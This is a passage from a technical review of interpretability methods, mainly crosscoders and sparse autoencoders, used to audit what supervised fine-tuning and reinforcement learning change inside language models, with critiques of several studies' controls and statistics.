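Each feature k therefore has two output directions, d_k,base and d_k,post, one from each decoder. In the original design, training minimises

‖a_base − â_base‖² + ‖a_post − â_post‖² + λ Σ_k f_k (‖d_k,base‖ + ‖d_k,post‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction. The last term is an L1 sparsity penalty. It charges each feature for its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, and λ sets the price.

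If a feature helps to reconstruct only the post-trained model, its base direction adds to the penalty and brings no benefit, so training should shrink that direction to zero. Auditors therefore look for new features by comparing the two lengths:

R_k = ‖d_k,post‖ / (‖d_k,base‖ + ‖d_k,post‖)

An R near 0 suggests that the feature exists only in the base model, near 0.5 that both models share it, and near 1 that it is new in the post-trained model. If a feature's directions have lengths of 0.3 in the base model and 0.9 in the post-trained model, R is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75, halfway between shared and new.

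Cutoffs and formulas differ between papers. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) divide the difference between the lengths by the larger length and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The same feature scores 0.83 on their scale. They count a feature as new if it scores at least 0.9, which corresponds to an R of about 0.83. They also found that the chat model they studied had larger activations overall, which pushed even shared features above the midpoint.

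*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) applied a ratio of this kind to three Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. The features it attributes to the fine-tuned models include one for self-reflection, which often involves the word "wait", and one for verifying a solution. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that models usually pick up "wait" from reasoning traces. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also used crosscoders, to study models' internal states before they write "wait".

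A high ratio doesn't prove that post-training created a concept. The base model might already have a direction for doubting a step but use it only when reading arguments on web forums, while the post-trained model uses it throughout its mathematics. A crosscoder feature has a single activation strength for both models, so one shared feature can't describe this well, and the crosscoder may learn a separate "new" feature for the mathematics. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has begun to activate in new contexts. This distinction matters for an audit of reasoning habits because RL may mostly change when a model uses habits it already had.

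### Why a shared feature can look new

The L1 penalty can make a concept look new even when it fires in the same places in both models. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) describe running into this problem when they trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most seemed to be noise, judging by what they fired on.

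Minder and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. In the first, Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak but real base direction. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1, and its concept contributes 0.5 to the post-trained model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's. Training sets the length n of each direction to minimise (c − n)² + λn, where c is the true contribution. The best length is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the post-trained direction gets a length of 0.3 and the base direction gets zero. R is then 1, although the true contributions would give 0.71.

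In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a post-only feature that fire together. The L1 penalty is the same either way, because f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_post‖) equals f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_post‖. Training therefore doesn't favor the single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one classified as base-only and the other as post-only, that had exactly the same direction.

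To detect both problems, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes the feature's strengths and its post-trained direction, and finds the multiplier β that best fits the base model's actual activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f_k d_k,post − a_base‖²

The sum runs over many tokens. The test finds β_post in the same way from the post-trained model's activations, then takes the ratio β_base / β_post. A ratio near 0 means the feature explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. To find out which problem occurred, the researchers repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and on the reconstruction error. If the concept appears in the error, the penalty shrank its base direction, and if it appears in the reconstruction, other base features already represent it.

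Most of the 3,176 features that the ratio of lengths had marked as chat-only failed this test. The researchers saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and for medical knowledge, so the problem isn't specific to Gemma.

The recommended fix is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the nk strongest feature activations in a batch of n inputs and sets the rest to zero. Because BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of feature directions, it removes the pressure to shrink a useful base direction to zero. It also discourages splitting one concept into two features, since both would count toward the limit. With BatchTopK, most of the features that looked chat-only passed the latent scaling test.

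Minder and colleagues also checked whether the features that looked new affected the model's behavior. They added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the 3,176 features that looked most chat-specific into two halves by the ratio of lengths. Near the start of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so an auditor with an existing L1 crosscoder can get useful results without training a new one.

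Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder's features don't capture everything that post-training changes. Using all their features, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap near the start of responses but only 59% over whole responses. There, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. This is a concern for auditing reasoning models, because the hesitation and rechecking at issue may come thousands of tokens into a response.

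### Features that crosscoders miss

Crosscoders are also biased towards shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain this in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, which they present as preliminary work. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the dictionary has too few features to represent everything in the models, most of those features end up shared. An exclusive feature has to fire often to be included, so it tends to combine several unrelated concepts.

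In the models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. They reproduced this effect in artificial data with 700 true concepts and 1,024 available features, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 features. To fix the problem, they reserve a small set of features, about 10,000 out of 250,000, for what the models have in common. These features have identical directions in both models and a much lower sparsity penalty, so they can absorb common activity and leave more room for narrow exclusive features.

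Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, modify the crosscoder to create the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC). Before training, the auditor divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A's features can't contribute to the reconstruction of B, so training doesn't push them to become shared. In tests on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, DFCs found more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the extra false positives are worth accepting in safety work, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than having to check a harmless one.

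In a DFC, the ratio of lengths is uninformative for an exclusive feature because the design sets the other model's direction to exactly zero. The auditor chooses in advance how much of the dictionary is exclusive to each model, for example 5%. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, and they recommend DFCs only as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

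The results also vary between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, changing the random seed or the size of the exclusive sets. A broad Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five, a Llama feature for American exceptionalism in four, and several narrower political features in only two or three. They also caution that their method can work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison an auditor of post-training needs. In preliminary experiments on this comparison, they found "mirror features", where each model's exclusive set contains features much like the other's. This is apparently the same pattern Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed.

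A small change in behavior is easy to miss because it barely affects the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that neither BatchTopK nor dedicated sets solve this when fine-tuning is narrow. They add a term to the loss for errors in predicting the difference between the two activations:

‖(a_post − a_base) − (W_dec,post − W_dec,base) f‖²

They set the shared features to zero when computing this term, so only the other features can account for the difference. They also train on responses from both models to increase the proportion of text on which the models differ.

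Dumas and colleagues used a simpler method, training an ordinary SAE directly on a_post − a_base. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions between Gemma's base and chat versions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. None of the SAE's features are used to describe what the two models have in common. But the test only covered chat training, so it hasn't shown that the advantage extends to reasoning models.

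### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to study why reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics often improves a model at other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often makes it worse at them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, and later repeated the comparison on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For SFT, they used solutions written by a larger Qwen model, keeping only those with correct final answers.

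SFT and RL both improved math scores. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 26.0% to 68.4% with SFT and to 77.0% with RL. Outside mathematics, the results differed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the same model fell from 78.5% to 51.8% with SFT but rose to 89.5% with RL.

For each base model, the researchers then trained one crosscoder on the base model and its SFT version, and another on the base model and its RL version. Most features had ratios around 0.5. After SFT, a substantial number had ratios above 0.8, and some came close to 1. Others were close to 0, which suggests that SFT also discarded features. After RL, very few features had ratios near 0 or 1. The researchers also trained a crosscoder on all three models at once, scoring each feature by every model's share of the summed lengths, so an equally shared feature scores one third for each model. This crosscoder showed the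 same pattern, as did the experiments on Llama.

Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT builds many specialised features while RL mostly adjusts existing ones. But they trained the crosscoders with the L1 penalty and report neither latent scaling nor a comparison with BatchTopK. Some of the "new" SFT features are therefore probably features the base model already had, whose base directions the penalty removed. The penalty alone doesn't explain the contrast, since the RL crosscoder had the same penalty and showed few such features. It is safer to conclude that SFT changed the models' activations more than RL did, which may or may not mean that it created more concepts.

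It's also unclear how much of the contrast comes from the type of training. The researchers attribute the differences solely to SFT and RL because both models trained on the same problems. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT. The SFT model also learned from another model's writing, while the RL model learned from its own. To separate these causes, one could fine-tune the base model on its own correct solutions, or lower the SFT learning rate until both models end up equally far from the base.

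To see when features appeared, Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each training run and trained a separate crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model. They listed the 50 features with the highest ratios at each stage. The SFT lists shared many features, while lists from consecutive RL checkpoints shared almost none until late in training. They infer that the set of features stabilizes early in SFT but keeps changing during RL.

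But this analysis compares features across separately trained crosscoders. When explaining why they built the three-model version, Shi and colleagues warn that the same index in two such crosscoders need not refer to the same feature, yet they describe no step for matching features across checkpoints. The large SFT overlap would be very unlikely if the indices were completely unrelated, so perhaps all the crosscoders started from the same random values and kept their features in roughly the same order. Even then, the low RL overlap has a simpler explanation than a change in the model's features. If hardly any RL feature stands out, small random differences between crosscoders will determine the top 50, and the list will change each time even if the model's features stay the same.

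### Do a few dozen features control generalization?

Shi and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a small set of features controls the RL models' ability to generalise. For each of five question-answering benchmarks outside mathematics, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They measured how much stronger each feature was in the RL model than in the base model at the last token of these samples, and kept features that scored above 20% of the highest score on that benchmark. The lists for different benchmarks overlapped heavily, by over 80% in places. Fifty features were on all five lists for Qwen3-4B, and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

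They then set these features to zero in the RL models and to 3.0 in the base models. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed on the selected questions and the accuracy of random guessing. They did not use LogiQA and PIQA, which test logical reasoning and everyday physical knowledge, to choose the features.

| Benchmark | Right to wrong, RL 4B | Right to wrong, RL 7B | Wrong to right, base 4B | Wrong to right, base 7B | Random guessing |
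|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2 | 21.9 | 36.3 | 12.5 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 24.4 | 20 |
| HeadQA | 21.2 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 14.3 | 20–25 |
| SciQ | 14.0 | 44.4 | 38.0 | 55.6 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | about 25 |
| LogiQA | 24.5 | 24.0 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 25 |
| PIQA | 17.6 | 11.8 | 28.2 | 32.9 | 50 |

The researchers take this as proof that the features cause generalization. But they tested only questions that the RL model had answered correctly and the base model incorrectly, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's accuracy and raise the base model's. Even an intervention that made the base model choose at random would appear to give it knowledge, because it would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right.

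The gains on LogiQA and PIQA, the two benchmarks meant to show that the features work on new tasks, were no larger than guessing would produce. PIQA questions have only two options, so whenever the base model changed a wrong answer, the new one had to be right. The gains on SciQ and, for the 7B model, ARC-Challenge are larger and harder to attribute to guessing. Some of the other gains are close to what a model would get by ruling out its earlier wrong answer and guessing among the remaining options, which is 33% on four-option questions and 25% on five-option questions.

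Shi and colleagues also report no control with random features. They could have set 50 other active features to zero, or raised 50 others to 3.0, and checked whether fewer answers changed. Because 3.0 may be far above what some features normally reach, the control should match the size of the total change as well as the number of features. The simplest further check is to run the intervention on all the questions. If raising the features helps the base model generalise, it should correct more answers than it makes wrong.

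The selected questions have problems too. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before RL and 76.1% after, so RL broke more answers than it fixed. The questions it fixed still count as evidence of generalization in this analysis. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on the same benchmark, about what guessing gives with five options. The model does well on SciQ, so it probably doesn't lack that much everyday knowledge and may have struggled with the test's format instead. In that case, some of the 50 features could simply help the model give its answer in the expected form, and their effect would resemble the gains that Lyu traced to answer boxes.

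The researchers' method of scoring features is another reason for doubt. They passed each model's activations through that model's own encoder matrix and subtracted the results, but in training the crosscoder uses only the sum of the encoders' outputs. Suppose a feature should have a strength of 4 at a token where the base and RL activations are nearly identical, ignoring the SFT model for simplicity. One training run might end with the base encoder contributing 1 and the RL encoder 3, and another with those contributions reversed. Both runs reconstruct the activations equally well, but subtracting the encoder outputs makes the feature look stronger in the RL model in the first run and weaker in the second.

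*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that this happens in practice. In four crosscoders that each covered three models, the undetermined part of the encoders was about as large after training as it was at random initialisation. The list of active features from a model's own encoder had only about a third in common with the list from another way of reading the model. If the crosscoders of Shi and colleagues have the same problem, their scores partly measure a fixed mismatch between two encoders. That mismatch could give the same features high scores on every benchmark, which would explain the overlap between tasks even if there is no feature for generalization.

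Some of the features may still matter, but without the missing controls, the experiment shows only that changing 16 or 50 features at once changes many answers. It also does little to distinguish better reasoning from a shortcut, because Shi and colleagues chose the features by their effect on short question-answering tasks and don't report what those features respond to.

### Tool use and a single feature

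Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to call external tools, a behavior that is easy to recognize in the model's output. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by RL to write structured tool calls. They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 of them DFCs, varying the dictionary size, number of active features, share of exclusive features and penalties.

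Shportko and colleagues first replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. Although reconstruction loses information, the share of prompts on which the RL model called a listed tool rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%, and it rose with all 48 crosscoders. The base model's share rose from 0% to 6.8%. They suggest that reconstruction removes noise and keeps the features that matter for tool calls. Another possibility is that the crosscoders pulled activations towards typical tool-use text, because half of their training samples came from tool-use data.

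The gain depended heavily on the crosscoder. One DFC raised the RL model's score by 64 points and another by only 7, although both had 8,192 features, with 160 active at a time. Penalising exclusive features also had inconsistent effects. The table shows the gain in points for DFCs that reserved 10% of the dictionary for each model.

| Dictionary size | Active features | Gain without the penalty | Gain with the penalty |
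|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 45 | 24 | 38 |
| 8,192 | 160 | 64 | 25 |
| 16,384 | 45 | 14 | 33 |
| 16,384 | 160 | 39 | 35 |

Shportko and colleagues report that the penalty lowered the average gain from 35.2 to 32.0 points at this exclusive share. But in the table it raised the gain in both cases with 45 active features and lowered it in both cases with 160. They trained only one crosscoder for each setting, so it's hard to know whether such patterns come from the settings or from chance in training. Reconstruction error, the standard quality measure, had almost no correlation with the gain (r = 0.08). Two auditors who each trained one crosscoder could therefore reach very different conclusions, and they couldn't use reconstruction error to decide which crosscoder to trust.

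For the result in the title, the researchers steered features from the RL model's exclusive set in one DFC. Multiplying one feature's contribution by 32 raised the share of prompts with a listed tool call by 65 points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). An ordinary crosscoder gained 47.5 points with its best single feature and needed 33 features to reach 70. The two designs showed no overall difference across all the combinations tested on both. The DFC's advantage was concentrating the effect in fewer features, which makes the effect easier to study.

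That feature is narrower than "tool use" suggests. It fires mainly on formatting markers, such as the tag that opens a tool call. A call also scores as correct if its name roughly matches any tool listed in the prompt, whether or not that tool suits the request. In the example that Shportko and colleagues print, the RL model's response before steering was that the request was unclear and needed more details. After steering, the model made up a user request to split a list into chunks and called the matching tool, which counted as a success. So the feature makes the model more likely to write a tool call, but the test doesn't show that the model got better at deciding when to write one.

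The researchers say much the same in their limitations. They describe their results as changes in the model's propensity to write tool calls, and they didn't test how much a better prompt would have helped the base model. The 65-point effect is the best result from a grid of feature counts and steering strengths. They measured it on 40 prompts and didn't repeat it on new ones, so the true effect is probably smaller. It does not seem to be limited to one layer, since steering a single feature gained at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers they tried. As a control, they steered features from the base model's exclusive set and found no effect, but in a DFC those features have no direction in the RL model, so steering them could not have had one. Steering random features from the RL model's exclusive set, with changes of the same size, would have been a more informative test.

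## Tracking features across training checkpoints

Comparing a model before and after training shows what changed, but not when it changed or whether the change grew along with the score. To find out, an auditor can measure features at checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Tracking a feature over time is only meaningful if, for example, feature 4974 refers to the same thing at step 0 and step 600. Researchers have three main ways to arrange this.

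| SAE design | Activations the SAE learns from | What can change between checkpoints | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Base model only | Feature strengths | The SAE may have no feature for what training adds |
| Retrained | Each checkpoint in turn | Strengths and directions | Retraining the SAE moves the features too |
| Pooled | All checkpoints together | Feature strengths | The choice of checkpoints shapes the dictionary |

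### A dictionary frozen before training

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned Google model, on four tasks. These included grade-school mathematics and MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At intervals during training, Chopra passed each copy's activations on held-out examples through SAEs that Google had trained on the original model.

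The main measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. At layer 22 of 26, the activations before and after MultiNLI training had a similarity of 0.960, but the lists of feature strengths had a similarity of only 0.557. Much of that drop came early, with feature similarity at 0.740 after 400 of the 2,000 training examples.

Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in features, but a cosine of 0.96 can reflect a sizable change in the activations themselves. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or 28% of their length. These SAEs also set a feature to zero below a threshold, so a small change in the activation can switch a feature on or off. Chopra doesn't report how much random changes of the same size would have affected the features, so it's unclear how much of the fall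 is specific to fine-tuning.

Another of Chopra's results comes from how the analysis counts features. Safety training appeared to disrupt 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and no other task appeared to disrupt more at layer 7. The analysis finds unusual directions of change, then lists the ten most disrupted features for each. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the totals had to be 30 and 10 regardless of how many features changed.

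A frozen dictionary also has to fit the trained model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from general text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's own activations added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text. The fit isn't always this good. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that base SAEs became much worse on a fine-tuned Gemma-2b but still worked well on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B.

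Different features may be active even where the old dictionary fits. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13–17% of tokens on which the base and chat activations differed most. Only 10–50% of the features active in either model on those tokens were active in both. They argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features in new contexts.

They tested this on refusals in Gemma-2-2B. They picked the 64 features from the base SAE that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate a direction known to control refusal. Removing the combined direction from the chat model cut its safety score from 1.0 to about 0.1. Removing a direction built from the 64 features that best separated the same requests in the base model cut the score only to about 0.7. The two sets shared five features.

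So a frozen SAE can find the basis of a behavior that the base model lacked, if the base model already had suitable features. The combined direction only partially matched the refusal direction (cosine 0.51). The researchers list reasoning among the behaviors they have not yet tested.

### A dictionary retrained at each checkpoint

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Track, a method for following small models through pretraining. It trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, then initializes each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one. Each later SAE needs at most a twentieth of the first one's training data, because its features start close to where they will end up.

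The method depends on the model changing little from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues show that one training step moves an activation by at most ηLG, where η is the learning rate, G is the largest gradient, and L is the largest change in the activation per unit change in the weights. Most saved checkpoints of Pythia, their main model family, are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between neighbouring checkpoints is up to 1,000 times larger.

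Xu and colleagues found that the directions of features keep moving after their meanings have settled. To check that their method, SAE-Track, hadn't caused the patterns they saw, they also ran the chain of SAEs backwards from the last checkpoint and got similar results. This helps rule out the possibility that early SAEs had used up the dictionary and left no room for later features. The backward run doesn't measure how much movement comes from retraining, because it also retrains the SAE at every step. They warn that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, and they don't claim that SAE-Track strictly follows individual features.

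The alternative is to train a new SAE from scratch at every checkpoint and match the features afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* does this for pretraining, matching features between neighbouring checkpoints to maximise total similarity. It counts an active feature without a match as newly born, and a feature that loses its match and stops activating as dead.

However, a feature can also lack a partner because the two SAEs learned different dictionaries. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs from different random starts on a small arithmetic model. Reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, but the SAEs' feature directions kept growing more alike for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can look finished while the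 directions agree barely more than those of random dictionaries. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that a "birth" happened in the model. *Features have life history* addresses this with two controls, one using a different random start and the other a larger training budget.

### The null step

*Retraining Is the Confound* presents a simple control that can measure how far features move because of retraining alone. Its data page is titled *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*. The paper is under double-blind review, so its results are provisional.

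The control takes the base model's SAE and retrains it with exactly the recipe used between checkpoints, but on activations from the unchanged base model. Since the model is the same, any movement of the features must come from retraining. The auditor then compares this null step with a real step between two checkpoints. One way to express the result is

retraining share = (1 − cos_null) / (1 − cos_real)

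where each cosine compares a feature's direction before and after the step. Suppose the cosine is 0.900 in the real step and 0.905 in the null step. The share is 0.095 / 0.100, so 95% of the apparent drift would have occurred with no change in the model.

The anonymous researchers trained 112 checkpoint SAEs across five fine-tuning runs, one supervised and four using PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO is based on. At layer 18, with one type of SAE, they report a share of 95.1%, or 91.3% after correcting for features that had stopped moving. This is presumably a ratio like the one above, in which case fine-tuning caused less than a tenth of the movement in that setting.

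The share may be much smaller in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, because pretraining changes a model far more than a short fine-tuning run does. The researchers caution that they repeated only the SAE training with different random seeds, not the fine-tuning.

With a frozen or pooled dictionary, feature directions are fixed, so this control is unnecessary. Feature strengths may still change for reasons unrelated to what the model learns from the reward, so these designs need a different control. One option is to train a second model with a meaningless reward and measure how much the strengths of the same features change.

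### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A pooled dictionary avoids retraining and can include features that appear late. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares the three designs on Pythia-160M, using the weights that turn the model's last activation into scores for the next token. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint described the early ones badly, and separate SAEs needed far more active features. A dictionary spanning the checkpoints described early and late ones with a single set of features, but it needed a separate encoder and decoder for each. Post-training changes a model less than pretraining does, so one encoder and decoder may be enough for post-training checkpoints.

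Du and colleagues track features across checkpoints with a single SAE, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already had instruction training, and trained it with GRPO on mathematics. They saved the model every 50 steps from 0 to 600, which gave 13 checkpoints. They collected activations from layer 27 of 28 at every checkpoint, rescaled them with shared statistics, and trained one TopK SAE on all of them. Then they froze the SAE and used it to encode each checkpoint's activations.

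For feature f, checkpoint t and N prompts, they compute the mean activation and the drift:

ā_f(t) = (1/N) Σ_i z_i,f(t)

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

Here z_i,f(t) is the feature's strength on prompt i, and T is the last checkpoint. If a feature averages 0.10 before training and 0.57 after, its drift is +0.47.

Only about ten features moved substantially. The table shows the drift of four of them in three runs: GRPO on hard problems, GRPO on a mixture, and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm.

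| Feature | What it marks | GRPO, hard | GRPO, mixed | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4974 | Arithmetic operators | +0.47 | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| 11240 | The start of a new reasoning step | +0.28 | +0.63 | +0.11 |
| 9724 | The edges of LaTeX formulas | +0.20 | +0.52 | +0.13 |
| 924 | Things and units named in the problem | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.55 |

Another strengthened feature marks breaks between paragraphs or steps, and another weakened one marks connecting text. The strongest features in 3B and 7B models also marked operators, breaks and markup. Du and colleagues conclude that a short run mainly changes how the model lays out its solutions. This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' crosscoder finding that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts existing features.

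The feature that strengthened most marks mathematical operators, and it's debatable whether operators count as formatting. A model that writes "12 × 4 = 48" where it used to write "that makes 48" may have changed only its style, or it may also calculate more reliably because it now writes out each operation. To find out, an auditor would have to check whether accuracy depends on the written operators.

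### How far to trust the drift measurements

Du and colleagues measure drift at the last token of the prompt, so their figures only capture the model's state just before it responds. They label each feature by the generated tokens on which it fires most strongly, although the SAE was trained only on activations from the last prompt token. Such an SAE may describe the middle of a solution poorly, and they don't report its reconstruction error there. A rise in the "new step" feature at the end of the prompt may mean that the model is preparing to write in steps, but it doesn't measure how many steps the model writes.

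Even at the prompt's last token, the SAE leaves about half of the activation variance unexplained, and this share rose slightly during training, from 52.1% to 53.9%. The finding that few features moved therefore applies only to the variance that the SAE explains.

The reported drift sizes are also hard to reconcile. In a comparison of layers, the largest drift of any feature rises from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, which is the evidence that the change is concentrated near the output. Yet the table above, which also has layer 27 as its stated default, includes drifts of up to 0.81, far above that maximum. The layer comparison used separately trained SAEs, so a difference in the run or in scaling might account for the gap, but Du and colleagues don't explain it. Comparisons within each table may still hold, but an auditor can't use the absolute values to judge whether a drift is large.

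About 86% of the total strengthening happened before step 50, the first checkpoint after the start, although Du and colleagues describe the change as gradual. The checkpoints therefore don't show how most of the change unfolded. To see in what order the features changed, they would have needed to save the model every few steps at the beginning.

A second method for finding relevant features selected those whose activation rose or fell with the reward across checkpoints. Most of these features again marked line breaks and section structure, and some had rank correlations with the reward of around 0.9. Correlations this high are easy to get from 13 checkpoints when both quantities rise over the run, so a feature that strengthened for an unrelated reason would have passed the same test.

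The results were only partly stable across algorithms. The drifts of all features had an average rank correlation of 0.42 between the four algorithms. GRPO and REINFORCE agreed fairly well on which features weakened most, with an overlap of 0.61 (shared features divided by all features on either list), but poorly on which strengthened most, with an overlap of 0.28. Many of the weakened features in one related model marked failures, such as garbled characters, stray Chinese text and endless line breaks. Reinforcement learning may therefore work partly by preventing such failures, and an auditor who looks only for strengthened features would miss this effect.

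### Correct answers and well-formed answers

Du and colleagues used three measures to test whether the strengthened features affect accuracy. As before, strict accuracy counts right answers in the trained wrapper, and lenient accuracy counts right answers in any format. Tag-rate is the share of responses with an answer in the wrapper, right or wrong. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times tag-rate, so a model can raise its strict score a great deal by using the wrapper more often.

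They added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's activations at several doses α. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.050 [0.023, 0.105] | 0.275 [0.203, 0.361] | 0.092 |
| Steered, α = 5 | 0.075 [0.040, 0.136] | 0.250 [0.181, 0.334] | 0.317 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 0.192 [0.131, 0.271] | 0.333 [0.255, 0.422] | 0.600 |
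| Steered, α = 15 | 0.117 [0.071, 0.186] | 0.200 [0.138, 0.280] | 0.467 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.000 [0.000, 0.031] | 0.008 [0.001, 0.046] | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 [0.117, 0.253] | 0.308 [0.233, 0.396] | 0.533 |

At α = 10, steering matched the trained model on strict accuracy and tag-rate. Du and colleagues report that random directions produced no such peak, which is good evidence that these features can make the model use the wrapper. If the tag-rate had risen as it did in training but lenient accuracy had stayed at 0.275, their product would still have risen by almost nine tenths as much as it did.

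The evidence about correctness is much weaker. The intervals imply about 120 problems per condition, so steering raised the number of correct answers from 33 to 40, and reinforcement learning raised it to 37. All three intervals overlap heavily. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more sensitive, since every condition used the same problems, but seven extra correct answers are still weak evidence. The dose of 10 was also the best of four on these problems, so its results probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

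Du and colleagues write in their abstract that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. That number doesn't match the table, where steering recovered 114% of the gain in strict accuracy, 115% of the gain in tag-rate, and about 175% of the very small gain in lenient accuracy. In these data, steering reproduced the change in format, but neither steering nor reinforcement learning clearly changed how often the model was right.

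Other runs gave similar results. A model trained with GRPO on GSM8K gained 23 points of strict accuracy on that benchmark but only 5 points of lenient accuracy. On MATH-500, which it hadn't trained on, it gained 13 points of strict accuracy and 3 of lenient accuracy, so the improvement that transferred was mostly in using the wrapper.

### Longer training and the arithmetic features

The 600-step run plateaued only because its schedule had reduced the learning rate. Du and colleagues restarted from the plateau and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 in the base model to 0.408, strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.408, and tag-rate from 0.108 to 0.983. By then nearly every answer was in the wrapper, so better formatting could add little more to the score.

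They regard the rise in lenient accuracy as a modest but real gain in reasoning. These figures also fit counts out of 120, which would mean that right answers rose from 36 to 49. The intervals would then be about 0.23 to 0.39 and 0.33 to 0.50, which overlap a little. The gain is more plausible than the one in the short run, but a larger test is needed to confirm it.

To look for features behind the reasoning itself, the researchers selected a small set, R, that were strong in the base model's rare correct responses, responded more to difficult mathematics than to trivial prompts, strengthened across four mathematics benchmarks, and dominated late in a response. They then ablated R in the trained model at the tokens where its features fired. Lenient accuracy fell from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. Ablating a set of formatting features changed accuracy by no more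 than 0.008, or about one problem in 120, and ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

Ablating R barely affected performance on general knowledge questions or logic puzzles. In one published example, the model's solution still looked organised, but its numbers were wrong. The features therefore seem to matter specifically for arithmetic, which is also Du and colleagues' interpretation.

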